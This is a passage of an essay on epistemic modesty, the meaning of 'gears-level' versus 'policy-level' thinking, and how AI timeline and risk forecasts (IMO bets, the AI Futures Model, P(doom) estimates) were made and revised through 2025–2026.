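But the gain is in the pair's mean score, and when the claim is true, the score of the person who said 0.9 falls from −0.11 to −0.51. In Yudkowsky's old example, five levels of Verizon support staff told George, a telephone customer, that his arithmetic was wrong. Suppose George is 99 percent sure of his sum and each of the five gives it 10 percent. Their average is about 25 percent, and moving to it improves the group's mean score from −1.92 to −1.39 but leaves George, who was right, thinking he is probably wrong.

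Demski replied that in timeless decision theory an agent chooses only for decision processes relevantly similar to its own, so the argument requires the other person to average for the same reason. If Alice moves halfway towards Bob and Bob stays put, Bob is following a different rule, and Alice should treat his opinion like any other evidence, with no extra step of averaging. He also argued that Alice can't always say she might just as easily have been the one in error. He borrowed the example of the dreamer to show this. Someone who is awake can tell waking from dreaming and a dreamer can't, so the two are not in the same position.

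This refutes the appeal to timeless decision theory, but Lewis doesn't need it. Alice's score depends only on what she believes. If she is equally likely to be the person at 0.9 or the person at 0.3, moving to 0.6 raises her expected score from −0.65 to −0.51 whether or not Bob moves. Lewis's outsider likewise says 0.6 without asking what Adam and Beatrice will do next. Bob's refusal to move matters only if it is evidence of how reliable he is.

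A commenter went further and said that averaging works best when the other person hasn't already averaged. In an example Lewis had worked through, Beatrice starts at 0.4, hears Adam's 0.8, and moves to the average, 0.6. Charlie, who also starts at 0.4, then averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 0.6. The three original opinions average only 0.53. Charlie's result is higher because it counts Adam's opinion one and a half times.

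Demski's second reply was that even people who all follow one rule can find a better one than averaging. He imagined a chip in everyone's brain that can't install facts or remove biases but can add programmed responses. The chip could make people average their opinions whenever they disagree, which would be better than doing nothing. A better program would first estimate how far each person deserves trust, so that badly calibrated people copy well-calibrated ones, who mostly keep their own opinions.

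In the earlier example, suppose the person at 0.9 is better calibrated and so gets three times the weight. Both people then say 0.75. If the claim is true, they score −0.29 instead of −0.51, but if it is false, they score −1.39 instead of −0.92. The weighting raises their average score only if the claims in such disputes turn out true more than about 68 percent of the time, so whoever sets the weights needs a track record to base them on.

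Lewis had already recommended giving more weight to more reliable people, so Demski's improved chip is close to Lewis's view. They differ over what happens without the chip, when each person must judge their own reliability and badly calibrated people are likely to misjudge that too. Demski didn't claim to know whether the best rule would bring people into agreement. He showed that choosing a policy doesn't commit anyone to averaging, which leaves open how often a person should overrule experts.

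Deference also has a drawback that appears only when a whole group follows the rule. One commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a crowd guessing a cow's weight in turn, each person mixing their own observation with the average so far. More deference always made the crowd slower to reach the right answer, but individuals guessed best at about 78 percent deference. The commenter had not published the simulations and warned that the results depended on the assumptions. For both this problem and Charlie's, Lewis's remedy is suitable. He advised people to keep two numbers, one based on their own judgment and one that also allows for everyone else's views, and to publish the first.

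### Demski's search for a definition of gears

Demski wanted policy-level thinkers to build a gears-level model of their own minds, so it mattered what counts as a gears-level model. Valentine's three tests had not settled the question. When a reader of *Gears in understanding* admitted being confused about the idea, Valentine answered "Honestly, so am I", and offered the tests as signs of something not yet defined. Demski tried to define it in a long essay in February 2018.

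Demski began with precision, the first feature on his November list. Yudkowsky had earlier treated it as the mark of a technical explanation. Demski imagined a Great Master whose detailed predictions always come true. A follower who believes every prediction has a very precise model with a perfect record, but does not understand why anything happens.

Perhaps, then, the important feature is another one from that list, that anybody can work out the model's predictions. People who know that a coin is fair, and know a little combinatorics, will all give a 31 percent chance of exactly three heads in five flips (10 of the 32 possible sequences). The follower's model fails this test because only the Master can say what it predicts. A model that passes also protects its owner from hindsight, since nobody can claim afterwards that it predicted something else.

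Now suppose the Master publishes his Doctrines, a long jumble of rules that always give the right answer. Anyone can apply them, so they pass. Demski compared them to a physics textbook converted into tables of numbers and sent to the Middle Ages with instructions. The tables work, but their users have no idea where they came from and couldn't reconstruct a lost one from the others, as Valentine's third test requires.

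Demski next proposed that having the gears is like knowing a proof. A person can believe a theorem because it is in a textbook, but only someone who can prove it sees why it has to be true. Similarly, followers can derive predictions from the Doctrines without being able to derive the Doctrines themselves. He therefore settled on a two-level definition. A conclusion is gears-like within a framework to the extent that one can see how it follows from that framework. It is gears-like without qualification to the extent that one can also see how the framework was derived.

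A large neural network does fairly well on the first level, since its weights fix its predictions. It does worse on the second, because another engineer who knew all the principles behind it would still end up with different weights unless they copied the data, the starting values and the training method exactly. Even a perfect copy wouldn't explain why any network that does the task well must have certain structures. Demski thought one could always ask for a further level of "why". When a reader objected that nobody can derive their whole framework, he replied that he didn't expect anyone to finish.

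Under this definition, whether a model has gears depends partly on who is using it, whereas Valentine had presented gears as a property of the model alone. The Doctrines, for example, may have gears for the Master but none for his followers. A reader of Valentine's post had already noticed this problem in the example of carrying the 1. The reader wrote out a full proof that carrying works, and remarked that most people who say "because you add ones and tens separately" couldn't produce it. For them the phrase is a hint at a derivation, and how much of the derivation they can work out from it depends on how much mathematics they know.

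Another reader suggested calling the two levels "gears" and "meta-gears". Demski said he was tempted by "policy-level gears", to refer back to his earlier post, but found it a bit confusing. The connection makes sense because he had called policy-level thinking the theory of mapmaking, and the second level is about how somebody made the map.

### Credit for old evidence

Demski had come to this question through logical induction, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) had developed. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who immediately sees every logical consequence of their beliefs. Logical induction instead describes a reasoner with limited computing time, whose beliefs are the prices in a market of competing traders. Traders earn money, and so gain influence over later prices, only by moving a price in the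 right direction before others do.

This creates a difficulty with old evidence. Astronomers knew about a slow drift in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein's general relativity explained it, and the explanation seems to count in the theory's favour. But in the market, a contract that pays 1 if the orbit drifts already costs 1, so a new trader who uses general relativity can't profit by buying the contract.

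This strictness is reasonable because a theory built to fit known facts shouldn't get full credit for fitting them. Demski described a similar case, a friend who says "I saw that coming" after every move in the stock market and always has a plausible story. Still, it would be odd to give general relativity no credit for explaining the already known anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

Demski credited Sam Eisenstat with a way around this problem. A trader can bet in advance that a particular method of producing theories will turn up one that fits the old evidence. If it does, the trader earns money and can stake it on the new theory's next predictions. This works only if the trader specifies the method precisely enough for others to check the result. Explicit models can therefore gain credibility from facts that everyone already knew, which gives them an advantage over hunches.

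Demski called all this "terribly informal", and his argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. The advantage applies to any method that a trader can specify beforehand, including a procedure for generating tables that nobody understands. He granted that this only came close to gears as he had defined them, and that the best strategy would combine gears-like reasoning with other kinds.

### Wentworth's test

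John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, proposed a simpler test in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019). He held that a gears-level model makes claims about the inside of a system, so looking inside could prove it wrong even if it predicted all the outward behaviour correctly. He imagined a box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of measurements, and the winning program is extremely accurate. But it can't distinguish a box with three gears from one with five, since both turn the wheel the same way.

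Such claims matter most when conditions change. Someone may attach a motor that turns the crank faster than any hand did during the measurements, or flip a switch on top that disconnects the gears. Wentworth's real-world example was the Phillips curve, which Yudkowsky had used against Hanson. Wentworth added that Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted the curve's breakdown in advance, using models of how individuals would respond once they expected inflation. Their prediction is better evidence for causal models than an explanation found afterwards.

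People can sometimes infer a thing's structure from its behavior if they already know something about how it works. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times. In 1979 the physicist E. T. Jaynes used Wolf's counts, along with some guesses about how people make dice, to conclude that one die was slightly shorter between its 3 and 4 faces, which anyone who found the die could check with calipers.

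Wentworth's test and Demski's two levels can disagree:

| Model of the box | Can anyone work out its predictions? | Can they derive the model? | Could looking inside refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program that won the contest | Yes | Only by repeating the training | No |
| A Doctrine giving the wheel's motion for each turn of the crank | Yes | No | No |
| A Doctrine that the box holds five meshed gears in a row | Yes | No | Yes |
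| Five meshed gears, seen through the open lid | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wentworth would count the five-gear Doctrine as gears-level, even though its believers accept it only because the Master says so. His test is easier to apply than Demski's, and it is the right one for deciding whether a forecast will still hold after the system changes. Demski's is better for deciding whether a person understands their own model, and it also covers mathematics, where there is no mechanism to look inside.

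Wentworth's *Anatomy of a Gear* (2020) explained why gears-level models are reusable. Their parts affect one another only through simple summaries, much as a gear affects its neighbour only through its rotation. If the middle gear of five breaks, the two gears on one side still turn together, as do the two on the other, so most of the old model still holds.

### Whether "gears-level" means anything new

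In December 2021 a LessWrong user posted the question *Is "gears-level" just a synonym for "mechanistic"?* and suggested that if so, people should say "mechanistic", which outsiders already understand. One participant had gone back to Valentine's post and found commenters defining the term in ways that didn't overlap. The participant couldn't recall a later use that "mechanistic" or "reductionist" wouldn't have covered, and was willing to drop the term.

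Some defenders liked "gears" mainly for its associations, since "mechanistic" makes people think of a meaningless universe. Others looked for a difference in meaning between the two words. One suggested that a single neat equation can count as mechanistic without showing how to change it when the underlying process changes. Another observed that physicists can rigorously reject a perpetual-motion machine because energy is conserved, without identifying what is wrong with that particular machine. A third proposed replacing both words with "causal", but met the objection that a proof has gears and no causes.

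Participants also disagreed about whether being gears-level is a matter of degree. Wentworth had called gears-level the opposite of a black box, which suggests a sharp line between the two. But even a gear is a black box to anyone who doesn't know what holds metal together, so people have to decide how much of the inner workings matters to them.

The objection seems mostly right. "Mechanistic" could replace "gears-level" in Wentworth's sense in nearly every case, and an outsider would understand it. The term is harder to replace when it refers to Demski's second level, because a model can be mechanistic even if its owner could not have derived it. But few people who say "gears-level" seem to use it in Demski's sense.

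### Why one term spread and the other didn't

"Gears" became ordinary vocabulary on LessWrong. By April 2025 more than eighty posts and comments linked to Valentine's introduction, and by August 2025 another 33 linked to Wentworth's. LessWrong's tag for the term has dozens of posts, some from 2026. Outside LessWrong, Wentworth listed "gears-level models" in the outline of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides on the Topos Institute's website.

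*Gears Level & Policy Level* drew only eleven links between November 2017 and December 2025, from seven posts and four comments. Two of the posts were Demski's own follow-ups on modesty and on explanation. One of the comments was posted in 2021 under Daniel Kokotajlo's criticism of the term "outside view". The latest link is in a question from 4 December 2025 about what to call a utilitarian who weighs consequences when feasible and otherwise falls back on guidelines such as telling the truth. Someone replied with moral philosophers' decades-old distinction between what makes an act right and how a person should decide. Links are a crude measure, since people can use a term without citing anyone.

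The idea behind "policy level" caught on more than the term did. The most popular post to link to Demski's proposal was *Being a Robust Agent* (2018), by the LessWrong writer Raemon, which listed "gears-level understanding of yourself" among the things a person needs to outperform common wisdom. This is close to what Demski meant by policy-level thinking, though Raemon called it "gears-level", the term for the skill Demski contrasted with it.

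Those who did pick up "policy level" could easily turn it back into the old contrast. In the 2021 discussion, one participant imagined someone claiming to have settled P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. The participant used "gears-level" for reading the proof and finding it sound, and "policy-level" for believing it because the computer scientist Scott Aaronson does. Demski had written *Timeless Modesty?* to separate policy-level thinking from that kind of deference. His own usage was not entirely consistent, since his February 2018 essay gave "inside view" as a near-synonym for gears, though he had written most of it before he proposed the new terms.

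## Forecasting AI and its risks, 2021 to 2026

Demski did not discuss AI risk in *Gears Level & Policy Level*. LessWrong's reference page *Inside/Outside View* lists his terms as an alternative to "inside view" and "outside view", but people who forecast AI have mostly kept the older terms or borrowed only "gears". Some of them do use policy-level thinking, though they seldom call it that, and a few have described their mistakes in enough detail for others to learn from them.

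### Kokotajlo's two lists

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo went further than Demski. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he asked people to stop using both "inside view" and "outside view". Two years earlier, he had reviewed the research on forecasting tournaments and recommended using the outside view far more. Since then, he had noticed that people, himself included, were applying the term to many different things. He drew up two lists from his memory of hundreds of conversations.

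| Things people call an outside view | Things people call an inside view |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | A gears-level model |
| Extending a trend | Extending a trend, with an argument for why it is the right one |
| Deferring to many people, as in surveys or markets | Deferring to a few trusted people |
| A prior probability, even a purely intuitive one | Intuition based on imagining the details |
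| Averaging the results of several methods | Having any model at all |
| Correcting for a bias | Knowing the subject well |
| Distrusting claims that sound weird | |
| Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines | Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines |

Cotra's 2020 model estimates how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, then projects when that much will be available, allowing for better algorithms. Kokotajlo explained that the model looks like an inside view compared with extrapolating economic growth, and like an outside view compared with taking the word of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Demski's features of gears-level reasoning describe the model better than either label. Anyone can recompute its forecast, but its estimate of the computation needed depends on an analogy between computers and brains, and Demski contrasted analogy with reasoning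 from first principles.

Kokotajlo's main objection was that people credit weaker methods with the good track record of reference classes. For example, someone who thinks their community is biased towards early dates for advanced AI moves their own estimate later, "in accordance with the outside view". They choose the size of the adjustment by intuition and do not ask which other biases might push the other way. Research on the planning fallacy does not support this, because its corrections come from the outcomes of past cases. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

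Kokotajlo also objected to a popular procedure in which a person makes some outside-view estimates, adds inside-view ones only if they feel expert enough, and weights the results by intuition. He said that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the tournaments, had not recommended this. Kokotajlo was happy for people to use any method on either list where it suited the problem, but he wanted them to name the method they used.

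His complaint about bias correction is also a complaint about bad policy-level thinking. A forecaster who adjusts an estimate by a guessed amount has noticed a bias but has not measured it or asked what causes it.

### What the reviewers kept

One reviewer rejected the proposal as too absolute, arguing that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" but nobody proposes dropping those words. The reviewer thought people should ban a word only temporarily, to work out what they mean by it, and recalled that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had tended to make conversations worse. Kokotajlo answered that he had never seen anyone use the slogan and asked for examples. Another review, on an older copy of *Taboo “Outside View”*, described a conversation that improved immediately after someone cited the post. These accounts all rely on memory, and polling the community, as Kokotajlo suggested, would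 have been a better way to find out.

A third reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth-mode forecast an outside view had made it sound stronger than it was, but still found the words "inside" and "outside" useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms, without implying that science favours either kind. That seems a reasonable use of the words, but it leaves no obvious place for Demski's second skill, since a person can study their own errors by looking for a pattern, a mechanism or both.

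A commenter who wanted to keep the term gave a good example of this. Some people had argued that AI systems now had roughly the computing power and intelligence of an insect, so human-level intelligence should arrive with human-level computing power. The commenter pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had both seen insect-level intelligence in much older machines, which Bostrom had dated to the 1970s. If clever people keep getting this impression from very different machines, it is weak evidence. Somebody replied that Bostrom had probably been joking, and the commenter accepted that a careful comparison of AI with insects would make the old cases less relevant.

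The commenter called this an outside view, but its reference class is people's judgements about machines. That class records how one way of judging has performed, which is what a policy-level thinker wants to know.

### A gold medal by 2025

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected sharper jumps. They looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score by the 2025 contest below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

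In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts on various risks answered a similar question. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | −3.77 |
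| Christiano | under 8% | below −2.53 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | −2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | over 16% | above −1.83 |

For comparison, a guess of 50 percent would have scored −0.69. Nobody did well, and the superforecasters did worst. But this is only one event, and it favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by a factor of two at the limits they gave. That is about as much evidence as one toss landing heads gives that a coin has two heads rather than being fair.

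The result is also weak evidence about whether to forecast from details or from past cases. Christiano had looked up old problems and medal thresholds before settling on his figure, so his miss does not count against reference classes in particular. Still, people who gave low odds to AI passing a hard mathematical test within a few years should give higher odds next time, though one miss isn't enough to work out how much higher.

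It is even weaker evidence about catastrophe. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median expert put it at 3 percent. A hypothetical forecaster might reach a figure like the first by giving a 20 percent chance to extremely capable AI this century and a 2 percent chance that such AI would kill everyone, which multiply to 0.4 percent. If the Olympiad persuades this forecaster to raise the first number to 80 percent, the product rises to 1.6 percent. The second number doesn't change, because solving geometry problems is no evidence about whether people can control such a system. Most of the disagreement about AI risk could be over the second number.

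### What is causal in the AI Futures model

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. At the end of that year, he and his colleague Eli Lifland presented a new forecasting model in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Kokotajlo calls the model "gearsy" and says he dislikes "inside-viewy", the word others might use. He thinks people should use such a model only after considering simpler questions, such as whether human-level AI is possible and whether serious experts expect it.

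The model starts from the exponential growth of AI's "time horizon", the length of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this horizon, defining a task's length as the time it would take a skilled person. The forecasters extend the curve and guess what horizon an AI would need to replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, a milestone they call the Automated Coder.

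They then add factors that could change the trend. Growth in computing power, investment and staff may slow, while AI may speed up AI research. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the last, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. After the Automated Coder, the model tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better taste speeds up research, which improves taste further, but new ideas also become harder to find.

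This loop speeds up if each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the one before, and slows down if each takes more. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, with typical settings and counting only improvements in taste, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take about 2.8 years at the old ratio and 7.4 at the new one. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of the new simulations, so the forecasters remain very unsure. But a critic can now dispute a particular number, which Hanson and Yudkowsky often could not do in 2008.

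Many of those numbers are guesses, as the AI Futures Project says it has data to support only some of the parameters and relies on intuition for the rest. The forecast also depends heavily on the shape of the trend. When Kokotajlo replaced his faster-than-exponential curve with an ordinary exponential and left his other settings alone, the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved back five years, to 2034. When he also used the faster growth of recent years, in which horizons doubled about every four months, the date became 2030. He was nervous about relying so heavily on one measure, which may become too expensive to continue as the tasks get longer.

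METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. Its median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is late 2032. The paper's author suspects that current trends would produce extremely powerful AI within a decade or so even without fully automated coding or superhuman research taste, so the conclusion depends less on the details of the larger model. But both models assume that computing power and algorithms will keep improving in roughly familiar ways, so the simpler model does not provide independent confirmation.

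### Corrections on top of the model

Both forecasters adjust the model's results. With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for the Automated Coder is late 2030. He moves it to mid-2032, mainly because the model probably contains undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. He is 90 percent confident of seeing the milestone by 2085, compared with 2062 in the model's forecast.

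The data shortage is a missing part of the model that someone could add, while the allowance for unknown mistakes is more like the planner's rule of adding 60 percent to every estimate. Lifland has a little evidence for making such an allowance. The earlier model had put a similar milestone in December 2028, he had instinctively said 2030, and he now thinks 2030 was the better forecast. He makes a smaller allowance this time because the team has tested the new model more thoroughly.

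Kokotajlo keeps the model's median and widens the range on both sides. He intuitively expects earlier dates than the model gives, and his intuition has served him well before. He thinks it is probably wrong this time but still gives it some weight. Both men adjust the model's forecast of progress after the Automated Coder to make it faster. Lifland's reasons for this are mostly causal. One is that AI may also automate the design and production of computer hardware, which the model leaves out.

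### Demski's three steps and a five-year revision

The old model, with its typical settings and a faster-than-exponential trend, had put the "superhuman coder" in January 2027. (This milestone is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder.) The new model puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the difference roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
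| Less acceleration from AI that helps with AI research | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

Lifland and Kokotajlo do not mention Demski's three steps, but the revision fits them well.

1. **Notice.** The forecasters found that they had made an assumption without realising it. If AI permanently doubled the speed of research, the old model permanently doubled the rate at which software improved.
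2. **Model the input-output relation.** They worked out how this had produced early dates. Suppose, as an invented example, that each doubling of software efficiency takes 20 percent more research than the last. Doubling the speed of research then halves the time to the next doubling, but four doublings later each one takes about as long as before the speed-up, since 1.2 multiplied by itself four times is about 2. The old model had left this effect out. It had also overestimated how much help AI would give before it could replace programmers, partly because of a programming bug.
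3. **Adjust the policy.** They changed how the model treats research, instead of adding five years to the old answer.

The new model's treatment of research is more sensible, which is the kind of improvement Demski hoped for when he told people to look for bugs in their thinking. But his planner could compare forecasts with the dates on which reports were finished, whereas the forecasters changed most of their model before they could test it against the event it forecasts. Only about 0.6 of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings implied.

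All four changes also point towards later dates. Four unrelated errors would all point the same way about one time in eight, so this could easily be chance. But the team may have built its first model in a way that favoured early dates, such as by paying more attention to what speeds research up than to what holds it back. A policy-level thinker would want to find out whether it did, because the new model may share that fault.

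A forecaster can't tell from older forecasts whether to move a new one earlier or later. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Tom Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's, originally gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and updating the model with new data moved its date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Adding thirty years to Davidson's original forecast, as Moravec did to his own, would have made it worse.

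### Correcting a forecast of something that has never happened

Forecasts of human extinction have no track record, unlike forecasts of AI's abilities, because extinction has not happened and nobody would be around to score the forecasts if it did. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts "P(doom)", the usual name for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, with a calculation by John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662, Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six. Anyone with the same records could check his calculation, but nobody can check a P(doom) estimate that way.

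Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports that his estimate rose from 3.38 to 17.42 percent in a little over a year. No outcome can show whether the first number was too low, the second is too high, or both were reasonable when he wrote them. Demski's planner adjusts for lateness after seeing ten late reports, but a person who suspects that they exaggerate disasters, or dismiss them too easily, has no comparable record to check for AI catastrophe.

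Even existing records may go out of date. *You are moving out of your reference class*, posted on LessWrong in August 2025, argues that AI is making old base rates as useless for planning one's own projects as travel times from the age of horses. The post is about personal ambitions, but its argument applies equally to a person's record of forecasting errors. If AI writes a report in an afternoon, the planner's habit of running 60 percent late is little help in predicting when the next report will be finished. Knowing that outside reviews take 20 days remains useful for as long as people do the reviewing. Knowing what causes one's errors therefore stays useful longer than a correction factor, but that knowledge still has to come from some experience of being wrong.

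The best reply is that policy-level thinking corrects habits of thought, which people also use on questions whose answers they later learn. Someone whose estimates of AI's abilities are consistently too low can correct them, and any risk estimate that depends on those estimates will change too. People can also publish forecasts of the steps that might lead to catastrophe, such as when AI will automate AI research or whether developers will catch a system that deceives them, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

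Some faults in a forecast are visible before the outcome is known. In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept his median date unchanged, but wrote that he had private information and expected his next revision to be towards an earlier date. Someone who can predict the direction of their next revision should usually make some of it immediately, unless a small chance of a large move the other way balances it. Likewise, if someone's P(doom) has risen every year and they expect it to rise again, their own expectation implies that the current figure is too low.

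This reply works for much of the reasoning behind a risk estimate, but fails at the most important step. In the invented example above, a good forecasting record would give more reason to trust the 20 percent estimate for extremely capable AI, but little more reason to trust the 2 percent estimate that it kills everyone. Assuming that someone who forecasts benchmarks well also judges that second number well means choosing a reference class, and nobody has the results that would show whether it is a good one.

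People can also decide beforehand what would change their minds. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post, proposes that people worried about AI pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically like the present. This is a policy in Demski's sense because it fixes a response before the observation comes in, and it makes it harder to keep postponing the date. The post acknowledges that "basically like it does today" is hard to define and asks readers to help. Without a definition, people who disagree now will probably disagree in 2028 about whether the condition has been met. An uneventful 2028 would also be strong evidence against the view of someone who had expected superintelligence by 2027, but hardly any evidence against the view of someone who expects it in 2040 and thinks it will be just as dangerous then.
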